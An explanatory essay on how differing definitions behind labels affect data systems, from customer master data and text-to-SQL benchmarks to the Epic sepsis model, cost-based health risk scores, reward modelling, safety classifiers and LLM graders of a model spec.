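Software first has to find the records that refer to the same customer, a task called entity resolution. A million records make about 500 billion pairs, so programs compare only plausible candidates, such as records with the same postcode. They then weigh the evidence from each field. Suppose surnames agree in 95% of pairs that belong to one customer and in 1% of other pairs, while phone numbers differ in 30% of the first group and nearly all of the second. If the two fields are independent, pairs with the same surname but different phone numbers are nearly 30 times as common (95 × 0.3) in the first group as in the second. *Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* (2026) notes that this kind of weighting still rests on a model by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter.

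Matched records can still contradict each other. Survivorship rules determine which source supplies each field, for example by preferring the most recent value or the billing department's address. *Optimizing Human Involvement for Entity Matching and Consolidation* (2019) mentions majority votes and estimates of each source's reliability, which are also the usual ways to merge several labellers' answers. The result is a golden record, the version that the organisation treats as authoritative. Companies usually keep a list that links the golden record to the original records.

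Here is an invented example for one customer, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

| Field | Sales system | Billing system | Survivorship rule | Golden record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | MIT | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Use the full name | Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| Phone | Updated last month | Updated in 2019 | Use the newest | The sales system's number |
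| Employees | 2,040, updated last month | 1,200, updated in 2019 | Use the newest | 2,040 |

The first two rules work well. The third may not, because the sales system counts the staff of Lincoln Laboratory, an MIT research centre, and the billing system doesn't. Both numbers are right, so applying the rule means choosing between two definitions of MIT by date.

### What a name includes

The employee numbers come from a diagram by Stuart Madnick, a professor at MIT's business school. In *Improving Data Quality Through Effective Use of Data Semantics* (Madnick, 2003), he separates two tasks that companies tend to confuse. The first is recognising that "MIT" and "Mass Inst of Tech" are names for the same institution. The second is deciding what the institution includes, which he calls entity aggregation. Lincoln Laboratory had a budget of about $500 million, roughly as much as the rest of MIT,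 so including it about doubles MIT's budget. Better matching software can't decide whether to include the laboratory, because "Lincoln Laboratory" is not another name for MIT.

Madnick's best-known example is the question "How many employees does IBM have?" *Exemplifying Business Opportunities for Improving Data Quality From Corporate Household Research* (Madnick, Wang and colleagues, 2004) lists a dozen names connected with IBM, including divisions, wholly and partly owned subsidiaries, joint ventures, and companies that IBM had bought and later sold. Which of them belong in the count depends on why someone is asking.

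An insurer setting a premium needs to count the people its policy covers. Under accounting rules, a parent company's financial statements normally include a subsidiary if the parent owns more than half of it. According to Madnick and colleagues, a stake of just over 20% can make a company an affiliate under bankruptcy law. If IBM owned 30% of a firm, IBM's financial statements would therefore usually exclude it, but it would count as an affiliate if IBM went bankrupt.

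A company's staff count also depends on how acquisitions are treated over time. IBM bought the software company Lotus during the 1990s. If a comparison of IBM's staff in 1990 and 2000 counts Lotus only in 2000, the purchase will look like hiring. Counting Lotus in both years measures growth better, but the 1990 figure then includes people who did not work for IBM at the time.

Two organizations can report different totals for their trade with each other even when they agree on what each organization includes. MIT bought IBM computers both directly from IBM and through shops. IBM's figure for sales to MIT will differ from MIT's figure for purchases from IBM if only one of them counts purchases made through shops.

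### Four correct price-earnings ratios

Madnick also looked up the price-earnings ratio of the carmaker Daimler-Benz, which is its share price divided by its earnings per share. Four financial information services gave these figures within minutes of each other:

| Source | Price-earnings ratio |
|---|---|
| ABC | 11.6 |
| Bloomberg | 5.57 |
| DBC | 19.19 |
| MarketGuide | 7.46 |

According to Madnick, all four were correct because the services used earnings from different periods. One used only the last quarter, and "a year" could mean the last four quarters, the calendar year, the company's financial year, or three past quarters plus a forecast for the current one. Some services published definitions, but these described the ratio only as price divided by earnings, which was true of all four.

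Madnick doesn't say which service used which period, but if earnings are steady, using one quarter's earnings instead of a full year's makes the ratio four times as high, and DBC's figure is about three and a half times Bloomberg's. Traders often see a low ratio as a sign of a bargain, so one who saw 19.19 on DBC one day and 5.57 on Bloomberg the next might buy heavily, even though the company hadn't changed.

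Madnick calls this misinterpreted data, though the trader would probably complain of bad data, because each service supplied the figure it meant to supply and the trader took it to mean something else. The distinction between misinterpreted and bad data is close to the one between definition mismatch and label noise. Bad data needs correcting at the source, but changing Bloomberg's figure to match DBC's would only replace one definition with another.

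Li, Dong and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale when they compared figures for 1,000 shares, collected from 55 websites in July 2011 (*Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, 2015). They matched the field names by hand and treated nearly equal values as the same, but the sites still gave an average of 6.89 different price-earnings ratios for each share, compared with 1.14 different values for the previous day's closing price.

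The team then examined 25 items by hand and attributed 46% of the inconsistencies to differences in meaning, 34% to outdated figures and 11% to apparent mistakes. The 46% is a rough estimate, partly because five of the 25 items were the ones with the most conflicting values. The team also inferred a difference in meaning when a site differed from the most common value on many shares, but a repeated mistake could cause the same pattern.

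Li and colleagues scored the websites by treating the majority vote among five well-known ones as the truth. Bloomberg, one of the five, agreed with the majority on 83% of items, while the other four agreed on 91% to 94%. They suggest that Bloomberg may have defined some fields differently. If so, a company that set its survivorship rules by such scores would trust Bloomberg less only because it used a less common definition.

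### One shared definition or several

David Loshin, a data management consultant, often asked clients "What is a customer?" In *What is a Customer?*, published by the training organisation TDWI, he writes that they usually groaned and rolled their eyes. Most of the organisations had either argued about the question in many meetings without agreeing, or avoided it.

Loshin still thinks departments should agree on their definitions. Leaving definitions unstated does little harm while each department uses only its own system, but small differences matter once someone compares or adds up figures from several systems. He recommends that departments list the terms they use, look for existing definitions, negotiate a single definition for each term, and record it where everyone can find it. His case is strongest where the differences arose by accident and serve no purpose.

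He also warns against merging records before checking how people use them. In one customer database, staff had filled a spare address field with notes such as "Tax exempt" and "Pays in cash". Address-cleaning software would delete these notes as invalid, although the billing department might depend on them.

Madnick thinks that attempts to impose one definition often fail, because people have good reasons to define things differently. No single definition of IBM suits both its accountants and a bankruptcy court. His group at MIT therefore developed Context Interchange, a system that lets each source keep its definitions and converts the data for each user. In *Addressing the Challenges of Aggregational and Temporal Ontological Heterogeneity* (Madnick and Zhu, 2005), they describe how it works:

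1. The organisations agree on a few general concepts, such as "share price", and on how each can vary, for example in currency.
2. Someone describes the conventions of every source and every user in these terms. Each description is called a context, and it can change on a given date.
3. Someone links each column of each database to a concept and a context.
4. Programmers write one conversion for each kind of variation, such as a program that looks up exchange rates.
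5. A user writes a query as if all the sources followed the user's own conventions. Software called a mediator compares the contexts, adds the necessary conversions and runs the rewritten query.

Suppose an American user asks for IBM's share price in Frankfurt from 20 December 1998 to 10 January 1999. The exchange quoted prices in Deutschmarks until the end of 1998 and in euros afterwards. The raw figures are 149.13 on 30 December and 75.05 on 4 January, so IBM appears to have lost half its value. The mediator splits the query at the change of currency and converts the prices in each part to dollars. The user sees $89.27 and $88.61, a fall of less than 1%.

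The mediator can also combine simple conversions. Profit may be net or gross, in any of ten currencies, and in single units, thousands or millions, which makes 60 versions. Converting directly between every pair would take 3,540 conversions (60 × 59), but the mediator needs three, one each for tax, currency and scale.

The mediator can convert a value only if it has the necessary information. To turn gross profit into net profit, it needs the tax, and to recalculate a price-earnings ratio for another period, it needs that period's earnings. Someone also has to write every context correctly and keep it up to date. Madnick and Zhu's worked examples, such as the Frankfurt query, show that the method can work, but not how often real users would get better answers, or whether the savings would cover the cost of writing the contexts.

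A firm could combine the two approaches by agreeing on separate names, such as "paying customer" and "active user", and recording how to calculate each. This would let a director ask for the right number without forcing one meaning on everyone.

### Evidence from inside companies

Academic studies of master data mostly describe how organisations manage it. *Designing a customer data model and defining customer master data* (Tyynelä, 2023), a master's thesis, describes a financial software firm that had recently acquired four smaller companies. Tyynelä held two rounds of workshops with staff from different departments, followed by a review. They agreed on a definition of a customer and a model of the data to keep about each one. The firm had not yet put the design into practice, so the thesis shows that a company can reach agreement, but not that agreement improved its decisions.

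*Master data management and its organizational implementation* (Vilminko-Heikkinen and Pekkola, 2017) follows two projects in one municipality over 32 months, using observation and interviews with those involved. A later paper, *Changes in roles, responsibilities and ownership in organizing master data management* (2019), examines how responsibility for data shifted during two such projects. *Managing one master data* (Silvola, Jaaskelainen and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews in eight large technology companies.

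Surveys cover more companies but rely on what managers report. In *Barriers to master data quality*, Haug and Stentoft Arlbjørn (2011) thought their survey was the first of its kind and asked others to check its conclusions. In *Master data quality barriers*, Haug et al. (2013) reported on a larger questionnaire and advised companies to treat poor master data as a mainly organisational rather than technical problem. That fits Loshin's experience, but a manager's opinion about the cause of a problem doesn't show that removing that cause would fix it.

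Consultants and software firms, which have an interest in finding that companies need help, also publish surveys. For example, Lünendonk's *Master data study* (2016) contains an article by the consultancy KPS arguing that digital transformation requires consistent master data.

None of these designs compares firms that agreed on their definitions with similar firms that didn't, or measures the accuracy of a firm's reports before and after it agreed on definitions. The idea that shared definitions improve company decisions is plausible, but it rests mostly on experience and argument. More recently, researchers have begun to run controlled tests on the narrower question of whether written definitions help language models answer questions about a company's data.

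### Tests of written definitions with language models

To answer such questions, a model usually writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, and software then runs it. The database's schema lists its tables and columns but rarely defines what counts as a sale. A semantic layer supplies these definitions. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) explains that the layer links business terms to the columns needed to calculate them.

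In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026), Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested three models on 100 questions about a retailer's data. Each model answered the questions once with only the schema and once with the schema and a document of about 9,000 characters. In this document, for example, "sales" meant online sales unless otherwise stated in the question. After dropping one question, they got these results.

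| Model | Schema only | With document | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The document corrected roughly four to seven answers for each one it made wrong, while the matching definitions of toxicity corrected only slightly more than they made wrong. One likely reason is that the models had no earlier idea of this retailer's rules to overcome. The document also explained oddities in the data, such as stock levels that must not be added up across days, so definitions alone can't account for the whole gain. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells semantic layers. The analyst who wrote the document had seen the data, but not the final questions.

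*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test, with 1,066 questions from a single enterprise on topics such as finance and staffing. The researchers compared Claude Code, a coding agent then running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with human experts on a sample of 212 questions.

| | Schema only | With full business documents | With a short list of relevant rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6.1% | 14.6% | 20.3% |
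| Human experts | 33.5% | 46.2% | 84.0% |

The experts could answer most of the questions using the rules, so the rules must have contained much of the necessary information. Claude Code had the same rules but usually failed to turn them into a correct query. Liao and colleagues also classified 982 failures by another model, Qwen 3.6 Max. In 54.6% of them, the main error was a filter that included or excluded the wrong records. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any in these tests and may follow such rules better, but no model can reliably guess a private rule it hasn't been given.

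A company can also enforce its definitions with software called a semantic layer. dbt Labs, which sells such software, compared using it with letting models write their own queries. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports overall scores of 72.7% with the semantic layer and 64.5% without it. The semantic layer answered the questions it had definitions for and failed on the rest. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev, its failures were typically refusals, while models writing their own queries tended to state wrong numbers confidently. A refusal is less harmful because the user knows to look elsewhere.

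*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) reports a similar test on invented car-dealership data, but with an added program that checked every query against the approved definitions and each user's access rights, and sent faulty queries back to the model. This removed all the errors that the program could detect. But Pillai scored the results with the same checks, so part of this success was built into the test. Models still sometimes answered questions about quantities with no approved definition, when they should have refused.

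The advantage of formal definitions over ordinary documents is less clear. *UniDataAgent* (2026) tested both on 40 real questions from a company. On the 22 questions that mainly required choosing the right measure, population or period, accuracy was 81.8% with documents and 90.9% with formal definitions, a difference of only two questions. Formal definitions did much better than documents on the other 18, which involved complete comparisons between regions or several measures at once.

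Definitions also change after someone has written a query. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, describe a February refund for a January sale. One definition subtracts it from February's revenue and another from January's. If the database contains no such refund, a query written for the old definition still gives the right January figure under the new one. Their experiment included 144 pairs in which the query did not match the definition's meaning, but 63 of these pairs still gave the right answer on the current data.

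The team then built small test databases with cases, such as late refunds, where definitions would give different answers. Using eight of these databases per combination, they caught 137 of the 144 mismatches and raised no false alarms on 36 combinations that had shown no difference in any test. The researchers wrote all the definitions and data themselves, so the detection rate may be lower in a real company.

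### From company records to training data

That last method would also work well for training data. To check whether two sources define "toxic" the same way, a developer can write comments that the sources might label differently, such as friendly swearing or a polite threat, and ask both to label them. This could reveal a mismatch even if such comments are rare in the existing data.

Madnick's separation of names from contents also applies to training labels. Two X-ray collections can share the label "pneumonia", as two records can share the name "MIT", but someone still has to find out what each source includes under that name. Survivorship rules are less suitable, because a rule that favours the majority or the largest source picks a definition without anyone considering which one suits the model.

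Converting from one definition to another is harder for labels than for company records. A sales database keeps the amount and date of each refund, so analysts can calculate revenue before or after refunds from the same records. A "toxic" label usually records only the annotator's decision, so when the definition changes, someone often has to reread the comment.

Context Interchange also depends on knowing where each value came from and what its source meant by it. Pooled training sets often no longer include this information, although developers could tag each example with its source.

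People querying a database can choose a definition that suits their purpose each time. An insurer can include Lotus staff among IBM's employees and an analyst can exclude them, using the same records. A classifier trained on pooled examples of "IBM employee" would give both users the same answer for each person, and changing that answer would usually require relabelling the examples and retraining the classifier. Users can put a definition in a language model's prompt, much as they would in a query, but the toxicity tests show that the model may keep using the meaning it learned before.

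## Systems in use, from hospital predictions to language model safety

A hospital that buys a prediction program gets a named score, such as "sepsis risk", but rarely has any say in how the developer labelled the training data. Outside researchers examined two such programs, both widely used in the United States, and found that the labels did not match what hospitals needed to predict. For one program, several other problems make it hard to tell how much harm the label did. For the other, the researchers measured the label's effect directly by training new models on different labels.

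### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and treatment works best when it starts early. More than half of American hospitals use patient-record software from Epic Systems. In 2018, Epic released a model that scored inpatients' risk of sepsis several times an hour. Hospitals could set it to alert staff when the score passed a cut-off.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic labelled cases as sepsis if they were billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed would usually have neither the bill nor the order. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although hospitals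 most needed help with the cases clinicians might miss.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared Epic's sepsis scores with a clinical definition in 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital. A stay counted as sepsis if it met surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it combined certain diagnosis codes with signs of inflammation and organ failure. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Singh thought the results differed because the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently, not because Epic had miscalculated.

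The Michigan test also differed from Epic's in its patients and in which of the model's scores it counted. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) varied only which scores they counted, using one clinical definition for 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also dropped scores from after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as a blood culture order.

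Timing alone could therefore explain the whole gap between Epic's figures and the Michigan team's. But the timing problem comes partly from how sepsis is labeled. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition, and the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. If the label dates sepsis from a clinician's order, a model can score well in training by picking up signs that clinicians are already worried.

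#### A new model and a new label

Epic began work on a second version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Epic changed the label to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) quotes the company as saying that sepsis "doesn't have a single, universally accepted definition" and that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it built the first model. Epic also switched to a more flexible type of model and had each hospital train it on local records.

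In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, using the Sepsis-3 definition for both. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. The improvement can't all be attributed to the new label, because the model type and training data also changed. The test also used the same definition that the new version was trained on.

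Sepsis-3 labels still depend partly on whether clinicians suspected an infection. To apply the definition to hospital records, the researchers counted an infection as suspected only if clinicians had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody suspected would still count as "no sepsis".

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) show the definition's own effect most clearly, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran one copy of the new version, trained on Sepsis-3, in nine hospitals around Boston without showing clinicians the scores. They then evaluated it on the same 198,494 encounters under three definitions. Average precision in this table is roughly the share of alerts that are correct, averaged over the possible cut-offs.

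| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

At least 3,466 encounters count as sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under SEP-1, more than the total number of SEP-1 cases. The model still ranked patients better by SEP-1 than by the definition it was trained on, perhaps because SEP-1 selects patients whose illness is easier to recognise. Average precision is lower for SEP-1, mostly because its cases are rarer, but it is about 13 times what random alerts would achieve, compared with about 8 times for Sepsis-3 and 6 times for the Adult Sepsis Event.

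The next table puts these results beside the other causes.

| What the researchers varied | What they kept the same | Version | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which scores counted | Definition and hospital | 1 | 0.47–0.87 |
| Health system | Definition | 1 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Health system | Definition | 2 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Definition | Patients and model | 2 | 0.85–0.94 |

Changing the definition moved the new version's AUC about as much as changing the health system did. An earlier study of nine hospitals suggests why location matters, since the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The last row may understate the label's effect on the first version, because all three of its definitions are clinical and none relies on billing records.

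It is also unclear whether the alerts help patients. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from the first version. That study identified sepsis patients by billing codes. If the alerts led staff to code milder cases as sepsis, the death rate among patients recorded as having sepsis would fall even if nobody's treatment improved. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 still used the first.

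### Cost as a label for health need

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. They choose these patients using commercial algorithms that predict who will need the most care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the inputs and scores of one widely used algorithm for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with data on the patients' later health.

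The developer had used the next year's medical costs as the label. The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Among the 5% with the highest scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

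The costs were accurate, so this was not label noise. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, which makes care harder to reach even for people with insurance, and to distrust and discrimination. An algorithm that predicts costs correctly has to give such patients lower scores than equally sick people who get more treatment. The developer had left race out of the inputs, but that did not prevent the lower scores.

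The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the label.

| Label | Share of all costs among the top 3% of patients | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions that flared up | 12.1% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Because nothing else changed, this is much stronger evidence about the label than anything in the sepsis studies. The developer had some reason to choose costs, since the programs exist partly to save money, and other companies, non-profit hospitals and government agencies used costs in the same way. But a hospital that wanted to find the sickest patients would have chosen a different label.

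Doctors reviewed many patients before enrolment, so they could have corrected some of the damage. In practice, 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

A label based on chronic conditions can also be inaccurate, because a condition appears in the records only after someone diagnoses it. A patient who rarely sees a doctor can therefore look healthier than they are. The manufacturer later repeated the analysis on its own national data and worked with the researchers on a label that combined costs with health. The combined label reduced the researchers' measure of bias by 84%.

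#### When more information makes things worse

Developers often give a model every input they have, assuming it will ignore any that don't help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this can make the model worse when the label differs from the intended concept.

The paper's main example is a model that predicts arrests because nobody can observe crimes directly. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be arrested again. But that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, adding it to the model improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime.

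Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general version of this. Leaving out an input improves predictions of the intended concept if, among otherwise similar cases, the input rises with the label but falls with the concept, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the model's predictions are linear in that input. Extra inputs can therefore make predictions worse when the label and the concept are defined differently, but they generally help when the two differ only by independent random noise.

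They tested this on an artificial version of the health-cost data, which Obermeyer's team had released instead of the real data to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details, and the other with 128, all about current health. At every program size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it selected more Black patients. Past costs had helped the larger model learn who gets expensive care.

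### What people prefer in a chatbot's answer

Language models also learn from a substitute for the intended concept. Developers want answers that are "helpful" and "harmless", but what they usually collect is a record of which of two answers a rater preferred. They use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The standard method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, assumes that

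probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If 60% of raters prefer A, the scores should differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

A difference of 0.41 between the reward model's scores for answers A and B can arise in two ways. Every rater may find A slightly better and choose it about 60% of the time, or 60% of raters may think a helpful answer is a thorough one and always choose A, while the other 40% think it is a brief one and always choose B. The reward model learns the same scores in both cases. If the second group grew to half the raters, the scores would be equal, as they would be if no rater could tell the answers apart.

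Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the causes of disagreement between raters in human preference datasets into ten categories. They found that most disagreements came from factors such as an underspecified task or the style of the response. A request to "tell me about Rome", for example, leaves open whether the user wants a paragraph or an essay, and two careful raters can make different assumptions. This finding conflicts with the usual assumption in reward modelling that disagreement is simple noise. In their experiments, neither standard reward models nor language models used as judges properly accounted for the differences between raters.

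This matters more for a language model than for a classifier that only estimates probabilities, because training on the scores can exaggerate a small majority. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The model that best balances reward against this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(*r*/β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the original model gave thorough and brief answers equally often, and 60% of raters preferred the thorough ones. At β = 1, the trained model would give thorough answers 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, a common setting in some methods, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to one, so it would give thorough answers 98% of the time. The 40% of raters who wanted brief answers would have almost no influence on its behaviour.

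The principles that raters follow when choosing the more harmless answer can also conflict. If a user asks how much of a common medicine is dangerous, refusing avoids helping someone who plans to misuse it, but answering may prevent an accident. *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites Buyl and colleagues, who argue that conflicts and gaps in the principles leave raters much discretion over which answer to rank higher. "Harmlessness" labels then partly reflect how raters used that discretion.

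### The same harm category in three safety classifiers

Developers also use classifiers to screen what users write and what language models reply. These classifiers sort text into categories of harm, such as "self-harm", which often have similar names but different definitions.

OpenAI's moderation service defines its self-harm category as content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, the category covered encouragement, information about methods, and replies that failed to direct users to help after they expressed an intention to self-harm. Llama Guard 2, released in 2024, adopted categories from the industry group MLCommons, and its self-harm category covers replies that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. Read literally, some texts fit one of these definitions but not another.

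| Text | OpenAI's moderation service | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply that urges someone to harm themselves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A disapproving scene in a novel that depicts self-harm | Yes | No | No |
| A reply that ignores a user's stated intention and changes the subject | No | Yes | No |

The first two definitions overlap, but neither contains the other. The unit that people label also matters. The third text is a failure only in light of what the user wrote before it, so nobody could label it correctly from the reply alone. Llama Guard changed its definition between versions, so a company that saved "self-harm" labels from both would have two categories from the same supplier under one name.

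Sources also group harmful content differently. OpenAI's moderation service separates hate, harassment and violence, whereas the first Llama Guard had one category for violence and hate. BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with 14 categories of harm, combines hate speech with offensive language.

In Meta's own tests of the first Llama Guard, the results depended heavily on the source of the test data. On Meta's test prompts, Llama Guard had an average precision of about 0.95 and OpenAI's service about 0.76. On OpenAI's test data, the two were almost level at around 0.85. These results are consistent with a difference in definitions but don't prove one, because Llama Guard had also trained on text similar to Meta's test prompts.

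### Graders that read one specification differently

Some developers now write detailed documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and use other language models to check the results. Giving every grader the same text ought to remove differences between definitions.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models of the time judged whether 5,000 responses complied with the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5% and o3 to 35.5%. The paper also gives the rate of agreement for each pair of models, so readers can calculate how often each model objected to a response the other accepted.

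| Graders | Same verdict | Only the first objected | Only the second objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 11.1% | 12.1% |

Claude was stricter overall, but that explains only part of the disagreement. If Claude had applied the same standard as o3 with a lower tolerance, o3 would have objected to almost nothing that Claude accepted. Instead, o3 objected when Claude did not on about a tenth of all the responses. The last row is more striking because its two graders objected about equally often but disagreed on nearly a quarter of the responses. All three graders gave the same verdict on only about 58% of the responses, and their kappa, in a version for more than two raters, was 0.42.

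The researchers examined the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the principles rather than oversight or error. In one case, the graders differed over whether deliberately leaving out relevant information breaks a rule about being factual. In another, o3 objected that a response lacked a financial advice disclaimer, even though the response was framed as educational. The Model Spec would have to settle such points before anyone could call either grader wrong.

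These figures probably exaggerate how often graders disagree about ordinary conversations, because the researchers used scenarios that force a choice between values. Some of the disagreement may also be random, and having each grader judge the same responses twice would show how much.

Models that answer users show a similar pattern. In the same research, even models trained on the same specification behaved differently when its principles conflicted. *Mind the Gap*, which summarises that work, reports that strong disagreement between models' responses was a good predictor of problems in the specification, such as contradictions or ambiguous rules. Developers can therefore use disagreement to find the passages that need rewriting.

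Disagreement is harder to notice when a developer uses only one grader. If its verdicts become training labels, choosing the grader also means choosing the definition. On the same 5,000 responses, Claude would have supplied about 630 more "violation" labels than o3.

### Whether a common core is enough

Developers can reply that labels don't need to be consistent in every detail. Almost everyone agrees that a response urging someone to harm themselves is harmful and prefers a correct answer to a wrong one. If most labels record such agreement, a model trained on a broad and partly inconsistent collection may learn what the definitions share, and that may be all its users need.

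The hospital studies offer some support. The sepsis model trained on Sepsis-3 did very well when tested against SEP-1. In the health-cost experiment, the 3% of patients with the highest predicted total costs accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, not far below the 21.5% for the top 3% picked by a model trained on avoidable costs. In the toxicity experiments, too, a new definition in the prompt changed the number of texts that models flagged much more than the order in which they ranked the texts.

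But in the health-cost experiment, the choice of label made a large difference despite the overlap between labels. The share of Black patients in the top group ranged from 14.1% to 26.7% across the three models. A developer might have missed this difference, because the models' predictions were highly correlated and each model predicted the others' labels reasonably well. The labels differed on too few cases to have much effect on the overall scores, and those cases mostly involved one group of people.

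How much conflicting labels matter also depends on what happens after training. A hospital program with room for 3% of patients admits only those with the highest scores, and small differences between labels decide who they are. Training a language model on a reward model's scores can turn a 60% majority in the labels into near-uniform behaviour. In both cases, examples on which the labels disagree affect the system's decisions more than its average accuracy would indicate.

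For language models, the evidence on either side is still mostly indirect. The three graders' 58% agreement on difficult scenarios suggests a substantial common core, although some of that agreement would arise by chance. Zhang and colleagues show that much of the disagreement between human raters concerns style and unclear requests. A model that adopts the majority's style may annoy some users without endangering anyone. A disagreement about whether to answer a medical question matters more, even if it is much rarer in the data. How far a developer can rely on the common core therefore depends on which cases lie outside it, which an overall agreement rate doesn't show.

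## Tests of remedies for conflicting definitions

A developer who finds that two sources define a category differently can convert the labels, keep the sources apart, train on the disagreement, or write out a definition for the model to follow. Researchers have tested all of these remedies, and each helped under some conditions. With any of them, someone still has to choose the definition first and then check that the model applies it.

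### Converting one dataset's labels to another's conventions

Training sets for object detectors can differ in which objects count and where each box should end. In the driving dataset Waymo, a "cyclist" is a rider and a bicycle together in one box, and parked bicycles don't count. Annotators for another dataset, nuImages, marked every visible bicycle. A developer who wants to add nuImages to Waymo has no photographs labelled both ways to train a model to convert the labels.

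Liao, Acuna and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets*, create artificial pairs instead:

1. They train a program on the source dataset to propose boxes in the source's style.
2. They run it on the target dataset's photographs, which already have the target's labels. Each photograph now has boxes in both styles.
3. They train a second program on these pairs to reshape a source-style box or reject it.
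4. They apply the second program to the source's real labels and drop those it rejects.
5. They train the final detector on the target data and the converted data together.

The team tested conversion on four combinations of datasets with three types of detector. Conversion improved the detector in all 12 cases, by an average of 1.88 points on a 100-point scale that measures how well the detector finds the right objects and places the boxes. A simpler method, which ignores the source's labels and relabels the photographs using a model trained on the target, did worse than no conversion in 8 of the 12 cases.

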